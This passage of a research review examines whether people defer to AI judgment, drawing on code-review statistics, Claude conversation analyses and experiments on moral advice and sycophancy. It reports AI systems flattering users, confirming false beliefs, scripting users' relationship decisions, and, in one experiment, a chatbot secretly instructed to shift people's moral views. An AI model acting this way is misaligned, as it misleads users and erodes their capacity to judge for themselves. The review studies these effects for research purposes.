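
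Yu and colleagues tried to separate experience from calendar time with a statistical model for each reviewer. Experience predicted approval, and the date added little. But a reviewer's experience grows as the months pass, so the two are hard to separate.

In the same projects, monthly approval of AI-written changes rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approval of human-written changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. So reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient about all code.

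Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation, where reviewers inspect less after many uneventful approvals. Their main reason is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. They argue that someone whose trust was growing for good reasons would approve more but inspect just as deeply. This argument is doubtful because reviewers comment when they find something to fix, so better code would produce more approvals and fewer comments even if they read every line. It is also reasonable for reviewers to inspect an agent's work a little less if the agent has earned their trust.

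Yu and colleagues concede that they had no direct measure of code quality, and all four main agents in the study received updates during 2025. The median wait for a review also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which they attribute to a longer queue. A longer queue would give reviewers a reason to hurry however much they trusted the AI.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compared human review in 2,135 open-source AI projects in early 2024, before coding agents were common, with review in the nine months to June 2026. In both periods, about 80% of accepted changes with no detected AI use had at least one human review. The typical rate for AI-written changes was 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap vanished when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account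 for it.

People still review most changes, but they comment less on each line. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 rate for AI-written changes and 46% for the rest. Meanwhile, the typical regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code. Multiplying 2.8 by 0.46 gives about 1.3, so reviewers may be writing at least as many comments as before, spread over far more code. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different groups of people, but it suggests that the amount of code has grown faster than reviewers' capacity to check it, which can happen without anyone trusting AI more.

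Fewer errors might explain why comments dropped on AI-written code, but comments fell almost as steeply on code where Bodkin and colleagues detected no AI. The comparison is imperfect because their methods miss a lot of AI use, and some of the supposedly human code was probably AI-written.

Bodkin and colleagues also found 42 accounts that each had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter. These accounts' share of all accepted changes grew from 4.7% to 15.2%, while the share of their changes that a human reviewed fell from about 50% to below 30%. If people had reviewed a constant 80% of changes from all other accounts, the overall share reviewed would have dropped from about 79% to 72%. Overall checking can therefore decline because a growing share of the work comes from sources that people never checked closely. They identified these accounts by volume alone and didn't establish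 how many use AI.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. About half (52%) said they carefully review most or all AI-written code, but 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with it. Also, 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible, so a review without comments may mean that the reviewer missed a problem.

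People sometimes accept faulty AI-written code quickly. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examined AI-written changes to the files that control how a program is assembled. Reviewers often accepted the changes with a "looks good to me" and few edits, although some contained insecure web addresses or passwords written into the text. Comparing how quickly reviewers accept faulty and sound changes would help show whether they respond to quality.

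### Checking outside programming

Evidence from other kinds of work is much thinner. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. The share who were confident that they could check answers to difficult problems rose from 85.7% to 91.4%, then fell to 68.1%. If four more people in the last wave had said they were confident, the share would have been no lower than in the first. The mix of participants also changed between waves.

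The question was about whether people could check AI output, not whether they did. The closest thing to a measure of behaviour is the share who used AI to check correctness, which rose from 52.4% to 69.6%. People may be delegating the checking as well as the work. This could catch more errors than they would find alone, but they would be relying on a second AI judgment to assess the first.

Unusually, this study also measured errors. Participants answered the same four maths problems in each wave and got 75.0%, 76.1% and 72.3% right overall. On the hardest problem, accuracy stayed near 50% while the share who thought their solution was correct rose from 63.6% to 93.8%, so fewer errors can't explain the rise in confidence. But the accuracy and confidence figures may not cover the same people, and the samples are so small that the result only justifies running a larger study.

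Search engines could provide far better data. Researchers could repeatedly measure how often people click through from Google's AI summaries to see whether that already tiny share is falling. They would also have to grade the summaries for accuracy, since people have less reason to open the sources behind accurate ones. For AI drafts, they could compare each draft with the version the person sent, and count changes to facts separately from changes to style. A fall in factual corrections would be worrying only if the drafts contained as many factual errors as before.

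DIGIT reports on a UK survey by UnlikelyAI, an AI company, in which employers estimated that staff spend two and a half hours a week checking or redoing AI output. That is almost as long as the 2 hours 41 minutes they spend using the tools. These are employers' guesses from a single survey, and redoing bad work isn't the same as checking it, but they are some evidence against the idea that workers accept whatever AI gives them.

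### Cognitive dependency as an early warning

A researcher who surveyed 299 employees in the UK has proposed that cognitive dependency at work may be an early, small-scale sign of gradual disempowerment. All worked for organisations that had formally introduced AI, in sectors including finance, healthcare and education. Most felt confident in AI output after a brief review. The survey also asked about deferring to AI and difficulty doing tasks without it, and daily AI users showed the strongest pattern on all four questions.

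According to the proposal, if people in courts, governments and the media also become less able to challenge AI output, those institutions may find it easier to reduce human involvement further.

The survey is weak evidence for this, as the researcher largely accepts. It was run only once, didn't test anyone's ability and let respondents decide what counted as a "brief" review. Answers to the four questions tended to go together, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.79 (a measure of consistency on which 1 means the answers move in step), but that doesn't establish that dependency connects them. Someone who uses AI every day for tasks it does well has good reason to be confident after a quick look, and would naturally be out of practice at doing those tasks alone.

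To serve as an early warning, dependency scores also have to rise before people get worse at catching faults. To test the proposal, researchers could follow the same employees for several years, occasionally giving them AI output with planted faults and asking them to do some tasks unaided. The scores would be a useful warning if people whose scores rise later catch fewer faults of equal difficulty. If those people still catch as many, their brief reviews were probably long enough.

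## Are people handing moral and personal judgments to AI?

If a reviewer approves faulty code, the program may crash and expose the mistake, but no crash would expose a mistake if a town council adopted an AI system's view that jobs matter more than footpaths. Researchers also can't plant a wrong value and count how many people catch it, as they could with faults in code, because there is no agreed list of correct values.

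People also need value judgments to object to anything else, so these judgments matter a great deal to the argument about disempowerment. The councillor's colleagues agreed that the warehouse would ruin the footpath, but she objected because she thought the footpath was worth keeping. If she had taken her view of what is worth keeping from the planning system, she would have had no objection to raise, however good her information or fair the appeals process. Someone who hands over a factual question can still compare the answer with what she wants, unless she has also handed over the question of what to want. Many philosophers think it is wrong to adopt a moral view just because someone else holds it, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

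### What people ask for

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analyses a sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026. In about 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health made up 27% of these requests, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

People can ask for advice without deferring to it, and 22% of these people mentioned also consulting family, professionals or other sources. Some said they used AI because they couldn't get or afford a professional, so they may have had no other source of advice. Anthropic can't tell from the transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

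Researchers at Stanford University independently studied about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic, which gave them access, reports that over half involved people delegating consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo. But in nearly three-quarters of conversations people set the direction, and they usually adapted what Claude produced. That looks more like delegation than deference, though people may still have deferred to Claude on some decisions. For example, a tenant might rewrite Claude's letter to her landlord but let Claude decide whether to threaten legal action.

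### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

The fullest evidence on delegated value judgments comes from Sharma and colleagues, who studied 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. They use the term "situational disempowerment" for false beliefs, value judgments that aren't a person's own, and actions against that person's values, and they treat it as a matter of degree. By values they mean lasting principles that guide a person across many situations, not passing preferences.

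A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would disempower the person. They compare this to visiting a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and shapes how the patient understands her own health. That power creates the potential for disempowerment even if the doctor never abuses it.

One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a scale from none to severe.

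| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Beliefs** | The AI leaves minor errors uncorrected | The AI supports questionable beliefs | The AI confirms delusions or makes up information |
| **Value judgments** | The person occasionally asks for the AI's opinion | The person regularly asks the AI to settle what is right or wrong | The person systematically hands over moral judgment |
| **Actions** | The person asks for input on minor decisions | The person regularly delegates some significant decisions | The person delegates many decisions across different areas of life |
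| **Authority** | The person treats the AI as an expert on some subjects | The person regularly ranks the AI's judgment above their own | The person submits to the AI completely |

Sharma and colleagues classify treating the AI as an authority as an amplifying factor, which may make disempowerment more likely but doesn't count as disempowerment itself. They put emotional attachment, dependence and personal vulnerability in the same category.

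Claude also grouped and summarised similar conversations, so the researchers could describe patterns without reading private chats. In one group, people repeatedly asked whether a partner was manipulative or whether they themselves were in the wrong. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told people to leave, and some ended relationships on that basis. Other people had Claude script their romantic messages, including the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying. They sent the messages almost unchanged and came back for the next one. Some people addressed Claude as "Master" and asked its permission for routine decisions. A few of these conversations were role-play. People who treated Claude as an authority more often cast it as a mentor or expert than as a master.

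Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases involving value judgments or actions were rarer. The analysis of moderate and severe cases covered 7,883 conversations in which people handed over value judgments (about 0.5% of the sample) and 13,172 in which they handed over actions (about 0.9%).

The rates were much higher on personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe for beliefs, value judgments or actions, compared with under 1% in software development. The 8% includes conversations in which the AI confirmed false beliefs or scripted messages, so the share in which people handed over moral judgments must be smaller.

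These rates are also rough. In the researchers' comparison, over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of the human ratings, but that is a generous test on a four-level scale. It counts a "mild" conversation rated "moderate" as agreement, and that one step is enough to put a conversation into the 8%. A high rating also doesn't prove harm. Suppose a woman describes how her husband controls her money, asks whether this is abuse, and leaves him when Claude says it is. Claude has acted as a moral judge, but she may now be living much more by her own values.

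The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, people had taken on false beliefs and often acted on them. In 0.018%, people had acted against their own values. Typically, they sent a message Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "It wasn't me." In the December sample, the researchers found nobody who had adopted a value judgment from Claude and later disowned it.

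Sharma and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean it never happened, because they could detect it only if the person recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. Changes in values are even harder to detect, because someone who has fully absorbed an AI system's values has no reason to disown them. The researchers would probably have found nothing whether Claude had changed nobody's values or had changed some people's completely.

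### Approval ratings and the rise during 2025

Sharma and colleagues applied the same scale to more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, from late 2024 to late 2025. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, whether it concerned beliefs, value judgments or actions. Approval was also above average when users had actually adopted false beliefs. It was well below average when they showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, often because they said they regretted it. So the rated conversations, unlike the December sample, included some apparent cases of distorted value judgments.

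If companies train AI systems to win approval, they might make these conversations more common. The researchers tested this with a preference model, which scores possible replies during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies and used the model to select from up to 32 replies to each. This selection did not make disempowering replies much more or less common, so this kind of training seems to encourage them less than users' ratings suggest. Sharma and colleagues add that the ratings might reflect a robust human desire to defer, in which case people are getting something they want.

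The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Few studies have applied the same measure of handing over judgment at different times, so this result bears directly on premise 1. The researchers decline to name a cause. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but built up over several months instead of jumping when they came out. People also talked more about personal subjects, but the rate rose within those subjects too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different kinds of people may have started leaving ratings.

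Better AI alone could produce such a rise. Suppose people rate 1,000 conversations in a month, 400 of them because Claude failed at a simple task, and 50 of the other 600 show potential for disempowerment, which is 5% of the 1,000. If a better model cuts the complaints about failed tasks to 100, the same 50 conversations become about 7% of the 700 rated, although people defer no more than before.

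### One conversation and a whole society

Sharma and colleagues judge deference by whether it distorts a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions. This is a sensible test of how one person fares in one conversation, but the argument about disempowerment concerns whether a whole population keeps its ability to contest changes over many years. People who follow a good adviser may end up better informed and happier with their choices than if they had decided alone, and the population could still lose that ability.

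Suppose a million people each ask an AI system once whether their town should allow more warehouses, and every answer leans slightly towards jobs. Each person asks for an opinion and makes up her own mind, so each conversation is mild at most and isn't counted in the rates above. Together, though, these conversations could change planning policy across the country. A conversation in which a man calls Claude "Master" and asks when he may eat lunch counts as severe, but it affects hardly anyone else.

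Sharma and colleagues accept part of this, acknowledging that they looked at conversations in isolation and couldn't follow anyone over time. They also think the effects can compound, because a person who keeps acting on values that aren't hers may end up in a life that doesn't suit her, possibly without realising it. They describe how the effects could spread from individuals to society as well, since teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work expresses values the people wouldn't have chosen by themselves.

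Under their definition, losing a skill could also be disempowering if people need it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on them. Working out what one values seems to be such a skill. Someone who always asks an AI system whether she has been treated badly may get good answers for years while becoming worse at judging this for herself. The study can't detect that decline, so its low rates are weak evidence against the argument, as higher rates would be for it. Experiments that follow people for days or weeks come somewhat closer to detecting it.

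### Following advice and deferring to it

Many people act on what a chatbot tells them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o, while a control group chatted with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. At follow-up, those who had discussed a personal problem had no higher well-being than the control group.

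The high figure for hobbies suggests that people will say they followed almost any suggestion that is easy to act on. No group had a human adviser, so it is hard to say whether 75.6% is a lot. People followed surprising advice more often, which is some evidence that they weren't just seeking approval for what they already planned to do. But they may have followed it because they found the reasons convincing, which wouldn't be deference.

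Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tried to distinguish deferring to advice from weighing its reasons. They used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell your uncle a laptop for $200 after learning it would fetch $300 online. In the first experiment, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o, though some believed it came from a human philosopher. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than people who read generous advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI, but the advice was about equally persuasive under either label.

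In the second experiment, 490 people first tried out a chatbot. It gave half of them absurd advice, such as dealing with lazy teammates through "daily interpretive dance sessions". When the chatbot then advised everyone on a dilemma, having seen the absurd advice made no detectable difference to how much people changed their judgments. In the third experiment, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with no reasons, though absurd reasons may have made advice less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people decide whether to defer one reply at a time, and do so whenever the advice seems good enough.

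This is an odd kind of deference, because people usually defer to an adviser they think is good. *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 people, found that participants accepted moral advice without reasons as readily as advice with reasons, whether they thought it came from ChatGPT or from a human adviser. The paper suggests that advice may simply offer an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, people have long had this weakness, and AI matters because it makes advice much easier to get.

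The evidence is mixed, however, on whether people are swayed more when AI gives reasons. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that, across 18 moral dilemmas, AI recommendations with reasons swayed people about as much as social pressure from other humans did, while unexplained recommendations swayed them less. This difference is consistent with people thinking at least partly for themselves.

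People are much warier when researchers ask what role AI should have. Across four studies with 2,604 participants, *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* found that participants were clearly more averse to AI moral advisers than to human ones. Even those who agreed with an AI adviser's decision expected to disagree with it in future more often than with a human adviser. In one study in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 302 people were more open to AI checking whether someone had followed moral rules than to AI making moral decisions.

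Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, found that this wariness grows as the AI gets more control. They offered 121 people a choice of three AI advisers for various tasks, such as replying to someone close after an argument. People turned down all three in 12% of cases when the adviser would only give advice, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act for them. When choosing an adviser for a dilemma, they most often picked one that used their own values to argue for the option those values seemed to count against. This suggests they weren't just looking for a verdict to adopt.

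People with stronger values were also more likely to refuse help. The third of participants with the strongest values refused it in 41% of choices about drafting, compared with 16% for the third with the weakest. If strong values make people reluctant to delegate, a population whose values weakened would delegate more. But the finding is only a correlation, and the choices were hypothetical. The people in these surveys may be as wary as they say and still be easy to sway, because they are much more careful about handing over the final decision than about letting AI influence the opinions that go into it.

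### Asking a chatbot instead of a friend

Friends and family are an important check on a person's judgment, because they know her and may tell her she is wrong. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Participants became slightly more inclined to take its advice each day. By the end, they found it more acceptable for people to seek advice and friendship from chatbots, and they felt more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than a friend or an expert.

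The researchers compared three versions of the chatbot. People became less comfortable asking other humans for advice when they used a version that knew nothing about them or one that remembered earlier conversations. This didn't happen with the third version, which drew on a questionnaire they had filled in, so the effect may depend on how companies design the product. But everyone in the study used a chatbot, so some of the changes might have come from spending five days thinking and answering questions about relationships.

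*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment with 1,364 Americans. Over three weeks, three groups had twelve conversations per person with an AI, which either flattered them and affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. A fourth group had no AI conversations. Every week, the AI groups rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their AI and from people close to them. They preferred people, but on a seven-point scale that preference was 0.37 points smaller with the flattering AI than with the neutral one.

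The effect was small (d = 0.19, about a fifth of a standard deviation), and it appeared early and persisted without clearly growing. Users of the flattering AI were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they spent as much time with other people. The difference in where people sought advice seemed to come from feeling understood, not from greater certainty about their own views. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to.

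A flattering AI mostly repeats people's own judgment back to them, so this is not deference to AI judgment. It could still weaken their capacity to contest that judgment. A man about to cut off his brother over a small debt may need a friend to tell him he is being unreasonable, and he is less likely to hear it if he has already talked it through with a chatbot that agreed with him. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics like this, where uncritical agreement could do harm, so the effect may be smaller in everyday use.

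How much this matters also depends on how flattering ordinary chatbots are. In Anthropic's guidance data, Claude was excessively agreeable in 9% of conversations overall and 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when people pushed back, compared with 9% when they didn't, so some people who contested the advice got agreement when they needed a better argument. Anthropic then trained newer models on situations like these. In a test built from earlier conversations where Claude had been too agreeable, the rate for relationship advice halved between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Companies can therefore reduce flattery, although many users seem to like it.

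### Changing minds without deference

AI can also change people's moral views even when they don't intend to defer to it. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. One example was a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. Participants then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings. It argued for leniency on acts they had judged harshly and for strictness on acts they had judged mildly. For another four cases, a different chatbot discussed something unrelated to morality.

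Among the 47 people who came back two weeks later, the average rating for acts they had judged harshly fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and to 6.81 at the follow-up. Among the 26 people who had also judged some acts mildly, the average for those acts rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67. Ratings in the comparison cases barely changed. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which the researchers take as a sign that participants didn't notice the persuasion. Views on how severely to punish the acts changed much less consistently.

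The sample is small, and the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people repeat them, even without a chatbot. The comparison cases started near the middle, so they would have shown less of this drift on average. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out the drift as an explanation. A larger study in which the chatbot pushed some people away from the middle would be more convincing.

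Even if the effect is real, it shows influence, not deference. These participants argued with a chatbot and may have changed their minds because it made good points, as people do when they talk with friends or read books. The same is true of *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), in which 32% of participants reversed their judgment on one moral dilemma, and 37% on another, after reading an AI's counterargument. Being open to good arguments is part of the capacity to contest, and a population that no argument could persuade would be worse at correcting its mistakes.

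This kind of influence still matters to the argument because it is what people would need to contest. Teng's chatbot influenced participants much as in the earlier illustration of drifting values, and two weeks later their ratings had not, on average, moved back at all. Participants didn't know they had been influenced, so this is little evidence of what they would have done if they had known. Researchers could test that by telling half the participants about the secret instructions and measuring how far their ratings then moved back. If the ratings of people who habitually ask AI for moral advice moved back less than other people's, that would link deference to a weaker capacity to contest AI influence.

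## Does deference follow how reliable the AI is?

People may accept more AI advice than they used to because the AI has improved, or because they agree out of habit. If the AI got worse, they would follow less of its advice if they were responding to its quality, but just as much if they were agreeing out of habit. The argument about disempowerment depends on whether people would notice that the AI had got worse.

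### The follow-rate gap

The follow-rate gap is the share of correct advice people follow minus the share of wrong advice they follow. It is large if people can tell good advice from bad, and zero if they follow both equally often.

Suppose an AI system advises three teams of hospital pharmacists on whether pairs of drugs are safe to take together, and it is right 90% of the time. The day team follows 88% of the correct advice and 8% of the wrong advice. The night team follows 80% of both, and the weekend team follows everything. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 900 are correct and 100 are wrong, so the day team follows 792 + 8 = 800 and the night team follows 720 + 80 = 800. An auditor who counted only acceptances would think the day and night teams were equally careful. But the day team's rate of following advice is 80 percentage points higher when the advice is correct than when it is wrong,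 while the night and weekend teams follow both kinds at the same rate.

Then an update makes the system worse, and it is right only 60% of the time. If each team goes on treating correct and wrong advice as before, this is what happens:

| | Advice followed, AI 90% right | Advice followed, AI 60% right | Right decisions, AI 90% right | Right decisions, AI 60% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Day team** | 80% | 56% | 88% | 90% |
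| **Night team** | 80% | 80% | 74% | 56% |
| **Weekend team** | 100% | 100% | 90% | 60% |

The day team follows less advice even though nobody told it about the update. The night team follows as much advice as before, including 320 wrong recommendations in every 1,000, ten times as many as the day team follows.

The gap determines how far deference falls. If the AI is right a share p of the time, and people follow a share C of its correct advice and W of its wrong advice, the share they follow overall is

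pC + (1 − p)W = W + p(C − W).

When accuracy drops, the share they follow drops by the gap, C − W, times the fall in accuracy. For the day team, the share drops by 0.8 × 30 = 24 points, from 80% to 56%.

The weekend team makes the best decisions while the AI's advice is good, so good results don't show that anyone is exercising judgment. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, describes following all of an accurate system's advice as mere compliance. Appropriate reliance requires people to distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

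A gap of zero doesn't prove that nobody is exercising judgment, either. The weekend team might follow all of the system's answers because last month's audit was excellent, and it might stop if the next audit is bad. Its deference would depend on the system's record but not on the quality of each answer. Researchers therefore need to test both whether people spot wrong answers and whether they learn from an adviser's record.

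### Faulty answers to short puzzles

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested whether people spot a chatbot's wrong answers, in three experiments with 1,372 participants. Participants worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Most participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

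In the first experiment, with 359 people, those working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those who could use the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident than people working alone (77% compared with 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

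The 79.8% figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and many of them presumably fell for the tempting answer. Someone who already had that answer in mind when the chatbot gave it still counts as following wrong advice. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, though it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot.

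A later experiment paid some participants for each right answer and told them immediately whether they had got it right. Without the payment and feedback, people followed 87.6% of the chatbot's correct answers and 80.0% of its wrong ones. With them, people followed 92.2% and 57.7%, so the gap grew from about 8 percentage points to about 35. Greater suspicion of the chatbot can't fully explain this, because people also followed more of its correct answers. However, they still followed more than half of the wrong ones. Because the payment and feedback came together, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

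### Cognitive surrender and cognitive offloading

Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides one's own reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, which means handing a limited mental task to a tool while keeping control of the reasoning. An accountant who decides which costs belong in a column and lets a spreadsheet add them up is offloading. If she asks a chatbot whether the firm can afford a new van and passes on the answer without checking it, she has surrendered. Rismanchian and colleagues use the same distinction to explain why calculators and search engines, which left the reasoning to the student, didn't cause the loss of knowledge that they found among students using AI.

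It is hard to tell surrender from offloading from answers alone. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted 73.2% of cases as surrender because the person gave the chatbot's answer, and 19.7% as offloading because the person rejected it and got the puzzle right. In the other 7.1%, people rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong. By this method, someone who worked carefully through the puzzle, made the usual mistake and found that the chatbot agreed counts as having surrendered. The figures also leave out cases where someone copied a correct answer without reading the puzzle. The 73.2% therefore measures how often people gave the chatbot's wrong answer, and only indirectly how little they were thinking.

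Shaw and Nave also say that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because people may be right to follow a statistically better system. The weekend team is in that position while its AI is good.

### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

Researchers used to worry more that people would rely too little on algorithms. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, a pattern they called algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore found that people often preferred an algorithm's judgment to a human's, which they called algorithm appreciation. Both patterns are real, and which one occurs seems to depend on the task and on whether people have just seen the algorithm fail.

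People's readiness to follow advice is separate from their ability to tell good advice from bad, so people who resist AI advice and people who welcome it could be equally poor judges of it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, measured both readiness and ability in ten datasets from studies published between 2019 and 2024. The datasets covered more than 41,000 decisions on matters such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and whether offenders would be rearrested. When the AI disagreed with people's initial judgment, they switched to its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and about 20% of cases where it was wrong.

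The gap is about 14 points, almost the same as in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, although people there followed the AI far more often. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Berger and colleagues counted only cases where the person and the AI disagreed, while Shaw and Nave counted every puzzle on which someone consulted the chatbot. Still, they are consistent with people having become much more willing to accept AI advice without getting much better at judging it.

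In the older studies, accepting more advice would have helped. The AI disagreed with people in about 34 of every 100 cases, and it was right in about 21 of those and wrong in about 13. People rarely switched to the AI's answer, and they ended up right in about 17 or 18 of the 34 cases. If they had always switched, they would have been right in about 21. More deference from that starting point would at first have improved decisions, even if nobody's judgment improved.

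### Learning from an adviser's record

People who can't spot a wrong answer might still learn which advisers tend to give wrong answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a chatbot, instructed to argue for a particular answer. The first four conversations gave the adviser a good or bad record, and the fifth tested how much that record influenced participants.

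The third experiment set the hardest test for the chatbot. In the fifth conversation it always argued for a wrong answer, and the researchers used the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, about 95% on average. Some participants had learned the correct answer after each earlier conversation, and others had received no feedback. These are the shares who switched to the chatbot's wrong answer:

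| | Chatbot right four times before | Chatbot wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| **With feedback** | 67% | 21% |
| **Without feedback** | 38% | 48% |

When people received feedback, they deferred more to a chatbot with a better record. Without feedback, they were no less likely to follow a chatbot that had always been wrong. The rates were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

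The 67% result shows that learning from an adviser's record is both useful and dangerous. These people had good reason to trust the chatbot, because it had twice corrected an answer they were confident about, but it then argued them out of a correct one. Someone who relies on an adviser's record has little protection against a reliable adviser's occasional mistakes, or against an adviser that is reliable only until the stakes are high.

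In the earlier experiments, the fifth conversation used questions that people were unsure about, and the chatbot was much more persuasive. With feedback, 95% of people switched to the chatbot's answer when it had always been right, and 61% did when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. People who had seen the chatbot fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet most still switched to its answer. Their low confidence in their own answers makes this more understandable, and Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. Still, the result shows that people can rely on an AI they distrust.

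### What people can spot without feedback

Even without feedback, people had some ability to tell good advice from bad. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when people started out confident, the chatbot persuaded them 81% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 48% if it was arguing for a falsehood. But people who had resisted its false claims didn't go on to treat it as a bad adviser. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

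Spotting falsehoods also depended on already knowing something about the subject. Across all four experiments, true claims were about one point more persuasive than false ones when people were 50% confident in their own answer, and 17 points more persuasive when they were 90% confident. People usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know, which is where they are worst at spotting falsehoods. Even high confidence didn't reliably indicate knowledge, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

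The study's design partly explains why people failed to learn how reliable the chatbot was without feedback. The chatbot agreed with people on half of the first four questions, and people were wrong on half of them, so they could not judge its quality from how often it agreed with them. Outside the laboratory, someone who knows a lot about gardening can ask a chatbot about roses and judge roughly how far to trust it on ferns. Earlier studies found that people could sometimes identify a poor human adviser without feedback, perhaps because some of the advice was absurd. Absurd advice may sound more reasonable when it comes from a fluent chatbot.

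### AI advisers and human advisers

In the fourth experiment, a chatbot advised some people and another participant advised others. Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the chatbot 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. The chatbot had this advantage from the start, before it had any track record. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in chatbots and lose it when they see mistakes, rather than building it up through good experiences.

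This is weak evidence that people defer to AI because it is AI. Nobody told participants which kind of adviser they had. Most of those with a chatbot guessed correctly, but about half of those with a human thought they were talking to an AI, and those people were no easier to persuade. The chatbot's messages were also about four times as long and contained much more mathematics. The human advisers were ordinary participants, who often had to defend an answer they didn't believe, and a physicist might have done far better.

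In the fifth conversation, the chatbot succeeded 78% of the time with true claims and 63% with false ones, a gap of 15 points. Human advisers succeeded 65% and 33% of the time, a gap of 32 points. The difference between the two gaps could be due to chance. If it held up, it would be worrying, because it would mean that people are worse at judging advice from AI than advice from humans.

People's deference followed a chatbot's reliability more closely than a human adviser's, as long as somebody told them the correct answers. By the fifth conversation, people followed a chatbot's advice 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% of the time if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%.

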